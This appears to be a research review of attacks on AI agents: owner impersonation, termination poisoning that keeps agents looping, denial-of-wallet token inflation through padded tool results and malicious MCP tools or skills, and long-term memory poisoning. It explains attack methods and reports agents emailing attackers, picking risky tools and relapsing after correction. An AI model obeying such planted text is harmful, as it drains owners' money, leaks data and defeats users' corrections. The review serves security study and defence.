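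One of the failed attacks would have cut two agents off from their owner. A researcher posing as their owner, Andy, emailed Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over his accounts and that they should stop listening to the impostor. Both refused, but their check was weak because they asked the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. On another occasion Doug refused a request to move a file, saw that Mira had granted the same request, and warned her about the pattern. The two then agreed on a stricter policy.

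Ash dismissed messages that looked like attacks but accepted a familiar name, a complaint and a polite request to monitor a file. A filter for suspicious text would probably have missed those too, because the words were harmless and the problem was that the sender lacked the authority to give the order.

Readers can't calculate a success rate from these refusals because Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Readers also can't use the trial to rank the two models. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, appears in eight of the sixteen case studies and accounts for most of the self-inflicted damage, but the testers also gave it the most attention.

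### How far the results carry

Scheduled tasks often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, two days after the relay experiment. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how long a recurring job would keep an agent busy. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. An agent with more initiative might do more damage before anyone noticed, or repair more of the damage.

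The missing control group matters most for the milder failures. On 6 February Ash told a researcher that its automatic mail checker had been down for more than ten hours, apparently because of an ordinary fault. With software this fragile, an outage that follows a hostile message could be a coincidence. That doubt doesn't apply to the mail reset or the overwritten files, because in both cases the agent carried out a specific request and the result was visible on the machine.

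Later work has drawn on these cases more than it has repeated them. *ClawSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, used them to guide its data collection team, which doesn't confirm the original findings. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026) has a method that would suit a proper rerun. It recreates publicly reported agent incidents in sealed containers with synthetic data and fake credentials, then runs five current models through them for about $3.28 per incident. Recreating Ash's mail reset this way, with the request coming sometimes from the owner and sometimes from a stranger, would supply the comparison that the live trial lacked.

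## Experiments that keep an agent running or raise its bill

Two agents in the live trial kept a relay going for about an hour, but the researchers had no undisturbed run to compare it with. Laboratory experiments supply that comparison, usually by giving an agent the same task with and without the attacker's text. Researchers divide the steps, tokens or dollars used with the text by those used without it, and call the ratio an amplification factor. Published factors range from about 2 to more than 14,000, partly because the attacks differ and partly because researchers divide by different quantities.

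The attacks use two mechanisms, often together. Text that the agent reads can make the model misjudge whether it has finished, so it keeps requesting tools. Each extra request costs more than the one before, because the harness resends the earlier tool results and the provider charges for them again.

### Making a finished task look unfinished

Some harnesses decide when to stop by asking the model whether the task is complete, and others stop when it replies without requesting a tool. Hostile text in the context can influence the decision in both cases. A harness could require a passing unit test or a person's approval before stopping, but most production systems don't, according to *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

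They call an attack on this decision "termination poisoning". The attacker can place text in at least one source that the agent will read, but can't see the system prompt or change the text once the run has begun. If the agent would normally stop after $S$ steps and stops after $S'$ under attack, the attack succeeds when $S' > \alpha S$. In the main tests $\alpha$ was 2, so the attacker had to more than double the number of steps.

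Xu and colleagues wrote ten kinds of hostile text. Some give false readings of the agent's progress. Others exploit biases that models share with people, such as deference to authority or reluctance to waste effort already spent. Two rearrange the task so that its parts seem to need endless checking or to depend on one another in a circle. Two more use praise or scores to encourage more work.

The experiment used 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and calculation. Each of eight models was run five times on every combination of task and strategy, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as usual. Praise was the most effective strategy, with an average of 2.71 times as many. A few combinations of model and strategy had the opposite effect. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking finished slightly sooner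 than usual when the text described circular dependencies.

In the detailed results, the models ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues contradict these results by naming Gemini 3 Pro as the most resistant model and GPT-4o as the most vulnerable, so their ranking of models is unreliable.

The tools were simulated and generated a plausible result for each call, which kept broken links and rate limits from lengthening only some of the runs. As a result, the experiment measured how long the agents worked but didn't test whether their answers were right.

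### Tailoring the text to the target

An agent can easily ignore fixed text that is unrelated to its task, so the LoopTrap program writes text for a particular model and task. It first asks the target four trivial questions, each with and without an injected instruction, to find out which kinds of pressure work. In one of these probes, GPT-4o took two steps to name the largest ocean, but eight when the injected text called for repeated verification.

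The program then drafts several hostile passages, picks the most promising and tries it on the target. If the run doesn't at least double in length, the program reads the record of the attempt and revises the passage. It gets three tries per episode and up to 20 episodes per task. With tailored passages, runs took on average 3.57 times the usual number of steps and 3.93 times the tokens, with a peak of 25 times the steps. The program found at least one passage that doubled the run's length for 86.3% of the combinations of model and task, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed strategy.

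In one task, GPT-4o had to find which two countries in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have the capitals furthest apart. This normally took about six steps. Generic text added one step, while text that mentioned the capitals and the distances between them increased the total to 24. GPT-4o spent most of those steps searching six websites for a table of distances. It eventually calculated the distances from coordinates and gave the same answer as in a normal run.

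This run ended, as did a similar one about baseball statistics, although Xu and colleagues describe the result of such attacks as unbounded execution. At the average factor, a six-step task grows to about 21 steps, increasing the bill and the wait. The experiment had a step budget, so we can't tell from it how long an agent without one would have continued.

The tailored attack also requires more of the attacker than the threat model suggests. The program may rehearse a single task up to 60 times, reading the agent's reasoning after each failure. An attacker can't do that with somebody else's agent and would have to rehearse on a similar one. The effort might be worthwhile for a web page that many agents visit for the same purpose.

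The attacks were less effective on tasks with checkable answers. False claims of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent can verify a calculation and stop, but has no clear sign that a search through historical sources is complete. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the mathematics category contained only eight tasks, and praise increased the steps no more on science questions than on mathematics, although they count scientific research among the open-ended subjects.

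### Why each extra call costs more

An agent that works for twice as long can cost nearly four times as much. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain this with a short formula. Suppose the starting prompt contains $P$ tokens and every tool result adds $T$ tokens. The first call to the model reads $P$ tokens, the second reads $P+T$, and call number $i$ reads $P+(i-1)T$. Over $N$ calls the model reads

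$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(P+(i-1)T\bigr)=N\cdot P+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls because the model rereads old results. It reads the first result $N-1$ times, the second $N-2$ times, and so on. The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which the harness usually keeps as well, and it assumes that nothing shortens the conversation along the way.

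If the starting prompt is 2,000 tokens and each result is 1,000 tokens, then over 20 calls the prompt accounts for 40,000 input tokens and the reread results for 190,000. The total is 230,000 tokens, or 115 times the first input. Over 40 calls, the prompt accounts for 80,000 tokens and the reread results for 780,000. That total is 860,000 tokens, or 430 times the first input.

An agent that isn't under attack also reads 230,000 tokens if it makes 20 calls and gets results of the same size. An attacker who controls a tool can raise $N$ by giving the agent a reason to call again, or raise $T$ by padding each result. The padding stays in the conversation, so the attacker sends it once and the victim pays for it on every later call.

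Many providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. The saving depends on how often the provider finds the old text in its cache. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, caching cut the cost by about half on Mistral, where 58% of the input came from the cache, and by under 1% on Groq, where 2% did. Even with caching, the model still processes a growing conversation.

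### What the attacks cost in DoW-Bench

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with DoW-Bench, a test system named after denial of wallet. The attacker controls one outside tool that the agent is already allowed to use. The researchers tried six versions of the attack. The simplest pads each result and suggests another call. The other five vary the format of the padding, spread the calls across several tools, start small and grow later, ask the model for long replies, or adjust the padding according to whether the agent keeps going.

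The experiments covered 243 sessions, 35 of them harmless, on six model families. In the largest session, Mistral Large read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as on its first call. That was extreme even for the simple padding attack on that model, where the median ratio was 4,337.

The same attack did poorly on Llama 3.3 70B. All nine sessions ended within two turns, and the median factor was 39.8, slightly below the 42.3 of its harmless sessions. Padding that started small and grew later reached a median of 113.2. Across the models, longer sessions tended to have higher factors, so an attacker may gain more from keeping the agent working than from sending the largest possible result at once.

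The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025. These figures come from 78 sessions that had a listed price, only nine of them harmless, and they leave out caching discounts. Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10. A few dollars would matter little to one user, but a service that handled a thousand sessions a day at $3.40 each would pay $3,400 a day.

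Zhang and colleagues ran 40 further sessions on two cheaper models and gave every session, hostile or harmless, the same four turns and four tool calls. At prices that included caching, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as harmless work. Much of the gap between $3.40 and $0.025 therefore probably came from longer sessions, and an attack that can't add calls can raise the bill much less.

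### Malicious tools and skills

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other services. The model chooses a tool based on its name and description. The tool's publisher writes both and also controls the text the tool returns.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, made benign MCP tools costly to use by changing only their text. The altered tool returns the real result only after the model has made several calls, each of which must include long filler text. A search program tries small changes in the wording and keeps those that lengthen the run without spoiling the final answer. Most of the added cost comes from the tokens the model writes, for which providers usually charge more than for the tokens it reads.

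The team tested six models on 464 queries in a simulator. The attack increased output most for Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query under attack and 87 otherwise, a factor of 658. The smallest increase was by a factor of about 66.

The attack also slowed other people's work on the same hardware. An ordinary workload ran at roughly half its usual speed during the attack, falling from 3,594 to 1,672 tokens per second with Llama 3.3 70B. The long runs filled 35% to 74% of the KV cache, the part of GPU memory that holds the model's work on text in progress, while ordinary use typically filled less than 1%. An operator who runs its own models could therefore lose service for many users while the attacked agent still completes its task.

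An attacker can produce a loop without a search program. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 simple tools to an agent's ordinary set. Some prompt the agent to repeat checks, some prompt it to take on side tasks, and others send it through stages of refinement and back to the first. Each call looks like a reasonable response to the one before, so a monitor that judges calls one at a time could miss the loop.

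Lee and colleagues first tried the malicious tools on a simple research agent with 100 ordinary tools, where token use rose by a factor of at most 14.6. The malicious tools did more damage in Qwen-Code, a coding agent with 44 ordinary tools. The average factor there ranged from 5.5 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 142.4 for MiniMax-M2. MiniMax-M2 went from about 46,000 tokens and 82 seconds per problem to 6.5 million tokens and 38 minutes. Having many ordinary tools available often failed to weaken the attack, and in most of the comparisons on the research agent, the factor was at least as high as with the malicious tools alone.

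The coding results come from seven programming problems that every model could solve without the attack. Lee and colleagues chose easy problems to get a cleaner comparison, because models sometimes fall into long loops on hard ones without any attacker. For the same reason, an operator who sees an agent looping on a difficult task can't assume that someone has attacked it.

They also tested NoWait, a method that suppresses the words a model uses to reopen its reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 still used 15.4 times as many tokens on competition mathematics. These tools add steps, and NoWait only shortens the thinking within a step.

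### Clawdrain on a working harness

OpenClaw, the harness from the live trial, lets users install skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a malicious skill with a verification process much like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* and ran it on commercial models. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of the study found an increase of 6 to 7 times in tokens, and about 9 times in one failure. In the current version, which covers three models, the attack used 2.74 to 16.40 times as many input tokens as a comparable ordinary request.

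The skill requires the agent to write out a long sequence at every stage, but an agent with a command line can write a short script to generate it, which the simulator did not account for. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote such a script early on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after writing part of the sequence itself. Gemini wrote fewer than 1,300 tokens even in the most demanding setting.

Its bill still rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents at list prices, because it read 218,697 input tokens instead of the usual 13,337. DeepSeek's input stayed near 150,000 tokens however long the sequence was. The script had removed most of the writing, but the harness still sent the instructions and earlier results back on every call, so the attack worked on these two models mainly through the rereading that the formula describes.

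Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the expected result in the two milder settings. In the most demanding one, it used 310,394 input tokens, went through compaction and failed to return the expected result. That run cost $1.01 at list prices, compared with $0.19 for an ordinary request. Caching would have lowered both costs because most of the input was repeated text.

### Why the factors cannot be ranked

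The largest factor in each experiment answers a different question.

| Source | What the factor counts | What it is compared with | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Steps | The same task without the hostile text | 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens over the session | The first call of the same session | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens, averaged over queries | The same queries with honest tools | 658 |
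| Lee and colleagues | All tokens, averaged over problems | The same problems without the malicious tools | 142 |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens, median | A comparable ordinary request | 16.4 |

DoW-Bench has by far the largest number because its baseline is a single call, so any session with several calls scores well above 1. One harmless session on GPT-4o reached 208.7, higher than the worst attack in *LoopTrap* or *Clawdrain*, so the comparison has no practical meaning.

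The factor also depends on the size of the first input. In the earlier example of 20 calls and 1,000-token results, a session that starts with a 100-token prompt uses 192,000 tokens, which is 1,920 times the first input. With a 20,000-token prompt, the session uses 590,000 tokens and the factor falls to 29.5. The second session looks 65 times less severe even though it uses about three times as many tokens. This probably helps to explain why Clawdrain's factors are low, since an ordinary OpenClaw request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens.

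Ranking models by factor within a single experiment has the same problem. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Seed-32B had the smallest factor but wrote about 85,000 tokens per query under attack, while Mistral Large had ten times the factor and wrote about 57,000. In the Qwen-Code tests, GLM-4.6 had a lower factor than MiniMax-M2 (101 against 142) but consumed five times as many tokens. Total tokens, total cost and the share of tasks completed would be more useful for setting a budget.

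The attacks also require different kinds of access. LoopTrap needs a passage on a page that the agent reads, while the other four need a tool or skill that the agent can use. *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) makes tool-using agents less efficient by rewriting the prompt, so a real attacker would need a way to alter what the user sends. An attack with a modest effect that works through a web page could be a more serious threat than one with a large effect that needs a tool few people would install.

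### How well the results fit current models

Most of the tested models are out of date. *LoopTrap* and DoW-Bench both tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and DoW-Bench and *Beyond Max Tokens* both tested Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Newer models have also replaced DeepSeek R1, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Clawdrain's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are more recent, although Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.6.

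A newer model may avoid some of the waste, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did by writing a script, but it may also follow a malicious procedure more competently. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark of MCP attacks in which models that used tools better were sometimes less resistant. The factors for particular models are therefore outdated, but the formula still applies to any harness that keeps resending old results to a provider that charges for them.

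### When the task finishes and when it doesn't

Many of these attacks leave the answer intact, so a user who checks only the answer would see nothing wrong except perhaps the delay. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, between 76% and 96% of queries ended with both a correct answer and the inflated run the attacker wanted. In *Clawdrain*, eight of the nine combinations of model and attack setting returned the expected result.

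The malicious tools in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* sometimes stopped the work. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy mostly held while token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8. But three models fell below 10% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and three lost more than 30 percentage points on competition mathematics. In Qwen-Code, the experimenters cut off several runs that had exhausted their budgets without producing any output. One had used 971 times the normal number of tokens.

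These losses seem to conflict with LoopTrap's finding that mathematics resists the attack, but the two experiments measured different things. Xu and colleagues counted steps and did not score the answers. The attacker's position also differed. A hostile web page can urge an agent to check its work, but the agent still chooses how. Lee and colleagues gave the agent malicious tools described as ways to check its work, and they suggest that every check became a chance to draw the agent back into the loop. A checkable answer probably protects an agent only if the attacker doesn't control the check.

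Earlier attacks had already made agents fail. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments in which prompt injection caused endless loops of actions more than 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues contrast their attack with one of those studies, *Breaking Agents* (2025), in which the repetitive actions often made the task fail.

Without a spending limit, an agent under attack may finish its task but leave a large bill. If the owner sets a limit, the attack can use up the money before the agent finishes, so the owner pays less but gets no result. Zhang and colleagues count both outcomes as denial of wallet.

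Starting a new conversation usually removes a hostile passage from a web page, but a malicious skill stays installed. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every call, even when the agent doesn't use that skill, and a scheduled job could run a malicious skill unattended. Dong and colleagues switched off scheduled runs to protect their accounts and began each trial in a fresh session. Their figures therefore cover single requests and exclude the cost to an owner who keeps the skill installed for a month.

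## Experiments on poisoned long-term memory

ChatGPT's maintenance message showed that a planted note can remain after the conversation ends, but it was a single case. Researchers have since run thousands of trials on poisoned memory, nearly all of them using notes that steer an agent toward the attacker's goals. These trials give good evidence of how often agents save such notes and later retrieve them, but much less evidence of how often a note can stop an agent from working.

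### Three events and one formula

A planted note does harm only if the agent writes it to memory, a later session retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent writes the note, $r$ the probability that a given later session retrieves a note that is in memory, and $u$ the probability that the agent acts on a retrieved note. The probability of harm in a single later session is then $wru$, which is 0.15 if $w=0.6$ and $r=u=0.5$.

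The write has to succeed only once, and every later session then gives the note another chance. Over $n$ sessions, the probability of harm at least once is

$$P_n=w\bigl(1-(1-ru)^n\bigr)$$

With the same numbers, $ru=0.25$, so the probability of at least one success in ten sessions is $0.6\times(1-0.75^{10})$, or about 0.57. Treating the sessions as ten separate attacks with a 0.15 chance each would give 0.80, which is too high because the note never reaches memory four times out of ten. The probability can't exceed $w$, however many sessions follow.

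These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that later sessions are independent of one another. Real sessions often aren't, since someone who asks about invoices on Monday will probably ask about them again on Tuesday.

All three rates also have to come from the same attack, so the highest $w$ from one experiment should not be combined with the highest $u$ from another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks on four memory systems and found that the stages interfere with each other. Rewording the hostile text to make it easier to retrieve cut the share of successful writes from 59.4% to 47.3%. The writing step also made retrieval less successful, because memory systems often store a rewritten version of the text. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when the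 researchers put the original text straight into memory, but only 77.9% of the time after the memory system had processed it.

### Getting the note written

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest write rate, for an attack the team calls sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides a passage in a document so that the assistant saves a false memory about the user, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The team built 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using realistic material such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences, and in the other 200 it concerned actions. One language model drafted the hostile passages and a second critiqued the ones that failed, until they had wording that worked across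 many documents and goals.

With its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false conversational memories and 91.5% of those about actions. When a separate program decided what to save, the rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with a memory tool, saved 64.2% and 6.5%. An older attack that disguised the false memory as a customer review worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. The 99.8% rate therefore applies to one model with one memory design, one kind of goal and a carefully tuned passage. The memory design alone made a large difference, as GPT-5.5's rate dropped with setups modelled on those of Claude and Gemini.

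Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of the attacks by hand on each of three public websites. They planted the memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 times on Claude and 22 times on Kimi. The attack therefore works outside the laboratory, but these rates are a poor measure of how often, because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded.

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, covers more ways of getting text into memory but only one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Each case hides one hostile passage in the material for an ordinary task, such as reading an email or running a script. Afterward, a second model searches the agent's memory for the planted instruction.

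The benchmark's "attack success rate" of 50.46% counts only these writes, so an attack scores as a success even if the note never has any effect. The rate is an average of 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's design, which has a looser policy on what to save and compacts memory after only 2,200 characters. A false fact with no command got into OpenClaw's memory 8.33% of the time and into Hermes's 64.50%.

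MPBench is less realistic for the common cases of email, Slack and web tasks. In these, the researchers pasted the hostile text next to the user's request, under a label that marked it as outside data. An agent in real use would have fetched the text with a tool and might have treated it differently.

### Bringing the note back

After a successful write, MPBench opens a new session with a related request and checks whether the response follows the planted instruction. The rate at which it does, which combines $r$ and $u$, was 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas on OpenClaw the model has to call a search tool first. Multiplying this rate by the write success rate for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives a success rate for the whole chain of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

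An attack that reaches memory more often isn't necessarily more harmful. On OpenClaw, a passage that waits for the user to agree to something routine reached memory in 68% of cases, but only 14% of those notes influenced the later session. A plain command to remember something reached memory in 18% of cases, and 44% of those notes influenced the later session. The two attacks therefore had almost the same overall success rate.

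Pulipaka and colleagues measured $r$ and $u$ separately. They mixed false memories with harmless ones and then opened new sessions, half of which were on topics related to the false memory. They gave every model the same false memories, whether or not it would have saved them itself.

| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| A memory manager retrieved the false memory | 90–98% | 3–18% |
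| The model acted on it once retrieved | 42–89% | 0–17% |

When the team combined all three stages, attacks on six models succeeded on related requests 41.0% to 73.9% of the time for conversational memories and 3.0% to 66.0% for memories about actions. The low end is consistent with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted on 60% of the related action memories it retrieved but hardly ever saved one. Because its protection came almost entirely from not saving these memories, it would presumably do much worse with notes written by a less careful model.

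If an agent retrieves only memories relevant to the current request, a planted note can disrupt only some of its tasks. The agent will retrieve a note about invoices when the user asks about invoices, but probably not when they ask about flights. To disable an agent completely, the attacker needs a system that loads every memory regardless of the request, as ChatGPT did in the maintenance attack.

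Attackers can also try to make a planted note reappear in unrelated sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zombie Agents* on two kinds of memory, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. (This is not the Yang group that built *MemoryDojo*.) The first kind, a sliding window, keeps only the most recent history, so an old injection eventually drops out. Their note was an instruction to reopen the attacker's web page before every action. Each visit put a fresh copy of the note into the window. After three rounds of exposure, the note stayed in the window through all 20 unrelated tasks that followed, while ordinary injections disappeared.

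The second kind of memory was a searchable store with 3,000 entries. The attack surrounded the malicious instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that almost any request would match one of them. The store accumulated about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, and roughly 23 of the top 50 search results were malicious.

The agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of the later rounds when it stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored lessons drawn from its experience. Rewriting the history seems to have discarded much of the hostile text as noise, which fits what Zang and colleagues found.

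Both versions need more from the attacker than a single infection. The searchable store accumulated its copies over 300 rounds of tasks chosen to lead the agent to the hostile site. The sliding-window version needs the attacker's page to stay online, so blocking that one address should let the note expire. The constant reloading must also have used the agent's time and tokens, but the experimenters did not measure this.

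### Acting on a stored instruction

A model might save a hostile instruction and then decline to follow it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tests this over four sessions, and the harness wipes the conversation between them. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. A planted memorandum among the documents says that outgoing emails must also go to an outside auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks for a draft of a project update, and Leong checks whether the agent sends a copy to the attacker. The document collection holds only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent is almost certain to see the hostile text.

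Leong ran this test on 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seven of them emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so at least once. Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 sent the email in one of ten runs, while its successor, GPT-5.1, sent it in all ten.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the attacker's address in memory in most or all of their runs, but none of them emailed it in 40 attempts. The user had asked only for a draft, and the three models sent just one email to anybody across all 120 runs. Leong then changed the last request to supply the project news and ask the agent to send the update. With this request, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. Storing an instruction and acting on it are separate events, as the title says, but the first task gave the models little occasion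 to act.

The wording of the saved note seems to matter. For GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding instruction in memory ended in a leak. In the other 23 runs, memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no mention of the address, and none ended in a leak. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, because a model that writes a cautious note may also be more cautious when it acts.

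These results also show that counting calls to the memory tool can overstate how often poisoning succeeds. GPT-5.6-luna used the tool in every run but never saved the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 saved the address four times, each time inside a security warning.

A faulty test can also show no leaks. In an earlier version of the study, a bug in the memory tool discarded the attacker's rule. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. An even earlier screen found no leaks in 210 runs, but the malicious document was missing from the collection.

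Leong also tested nine open-weight models, chosen because they were vulnerable. Without a defence, they emailed the attacker in 319 of 360 runs. Some of them searched the document collection during the harmless sessions and retrieved the original memorandum again, so the attack's persistence in those models can't be attributed to the saved note alone.

### How the harm adds up over many sessions

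*MemoryDojo* comes closest to testing the formula because it follows an agent through long sequences of work. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The hostile text normally appears in the first session. The attacker tried to make the agent send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel, transfer $10 or send a direct message. The main experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems.

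The table gives the results for the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work. For these tests, the researchers used hostile text they had tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% | 51% |
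| Mem0 | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% | 67% |

All five systems wrote some form of the poison to memory in at least 77% of runs, so most of the differences between them arose after that step. Graphiti, for example, often kept the complete hostile text in its records, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, without the instruction.

The assumption that sessions are independent fails most clearly for Letta. The attack affected 46% of later tasks but only 51% of runs. If each task had an independent 46% risk, more than 90% of runs would have been affected, given the sequence lengths. Instead, the agent obeyed the note on almost every task in some runs and never obeyed it in others. Letta's core memory is loaded into every session, so a note stored there can influence the agent each time. The four goals may also have differed in how easily the agent accepted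 them.

In a harder test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, so the poisoned memory had to compete with many more entries. Letta never carried out the attack. In Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task, so testing a single later task would greatly understate the risk over the whole sequence. The formula is more accurate here, since it predicts that independent sessions at that rate would affect about 60% of runs.

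Sessions also depend on each other because an agent that acts on a poisoned note can leave another behind. With A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned notes retrieved at least one of these later ones, and tuning the hostile text raised this share to 63%.

### Separating memory from the conversation

Researchers need two controls to show that a stored note caused an agent's behaviour. They have to clear the conversation, which might still contain the attacker's words, and check that a harmless note doesn't have the same effect. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built both controls into a test program called MemFlow.

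MemFlow took 36 real tools from each of two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired each tool with another that did the same job but was labeled as risky. The system prompt told the agent to prefer the safe version, while the planted note told it always to use the risky one. Once the agent had saved the note, MemFlow rebuilt the agent with an empty conversation and gave it an ordinary task, so the note's instruction could reach it only through memory.

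GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never picked the risky tool when their memory was clean or held a harmless note, but they picked it in 97% to 100% of trials when it held the hostile note. In a second test, the note contained a request for a faster payment routine that might skip safety steps, and the agents left out steps or changed their order in 53% to 69% of trials. They never did so in either control condition.

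The clean conversations are convincing evidence that the memory caused the change. The harmless note is a weaker control than it sounds, because it was an instruction to always use the safe tool. A note about something unrelated would have better tested whether any stored preference disturbs the agent's choice.

The setup also explains much of the near-perfect success rate. In the published examples, the hostile text is a user message that asks the agent to save a strong preference. The system prompt allows the agent to follow such preferences, and the harness then shows it the saved one. An agent that uses the risky tool under these conditions is arguably doing what it was told. MemFlow is therefore better evidence about $u$ than about an outsider's chance of getting a note written.

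In one harder variation, memory held 100 harmless records alongside the hostile one, and the attack still worked in 92% to 100% of trials. In another, a summarising step rewrote the request before saving it. The hostile preference then survived in only 61% to 64% of trials, but it still controlled the choice of tool whenever it survived, so summarising lowered $w$ without changing $u$.

### Correcting the agent in words

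In MemFlow's relapse test, the agent saved the hostile preference and used the risky tool. The user then said that risky tools might be unsafe and asked for the safe ones. The agent later went back to the risky tool in every trial, with all three models and both toolkits.

Unlike MemFlow's main experiments, this test ran in one continuous session, so the conversation still contained both the request that planted the preference and the correction. Either the conversation or the memory could have caused the relapse. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the memory, which is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the test with a rebuilt agent.

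The user in the published example also never asked the agent to delete or replace the saved preference. A correction that changed the record might have worked. The test does support the narrower warning that an agent may answer "understood" and still have the old instruction saved, so the user should check the file.

### Tools that destroy the memory

A malicious tool can disable an agent's memory without any of the three events. Hu and colleagues, who studied such tools, list four behaviours under availability. A tool can take over the computer's main processor, take over its graphics processor, delay its own response, or encrypt the files that hold the agent's memory, documents or login details.

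The tool encrypts the memory file, which makes every note in it unreadable at once. Unlike poisoning, this attack doesn't require the agent to believe a false note or find it relevant. It depends on whether the user installs the tool and the agent runs it. The owner will probably notice encryption sooner than poisoning, since an encrypted file fails to open while a poisoned one looks normal.

Hu and colleagues had coding models write the tools, and an automatic checker confirmed that each one did what it was meant to do. They produced 100 stand-alone tools for each of 13 harmful behaviours, four of which target availability, and hid the same kinds of code in thousands of real tools. With the commercial models, a working tool cost between about 1.3 and 3.3 cents. They didn't measure how long an agent stayed out of service or how much of its memory the owner recovered.

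The confidentiality category also includes a threat to availability. A tool that steals login details can use them to make many requests, which may exhaust the user's quota and interrupt the service.

### From steering to lost service

None of the memory-poisoning experiments planted a note telling the agent to stop working and then counted the tasks it failed to do, but a few contain indirect evidence.

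| Source | What counted as success | Evidence about lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | A planted instruction in memory, then a response that followed it | None |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A false memory saved, retrieved and used | Relative ease of planting sabotage goals |
| Yang and colleagues, *Zombie Agents* | The attacker's command carried out | None |
| Yang and colleagues, *MemoryDojo* | The attacker's goal achieved in a later task | Tasks completed, and recall of harmless history |
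| Leong | An email to the attacker | Whether the agent still attempted the user's email |
| Xu and colleagues | The wrong tool, or the wrong order of steps | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Working malicious code | Code that slows, overloads or encrypts |

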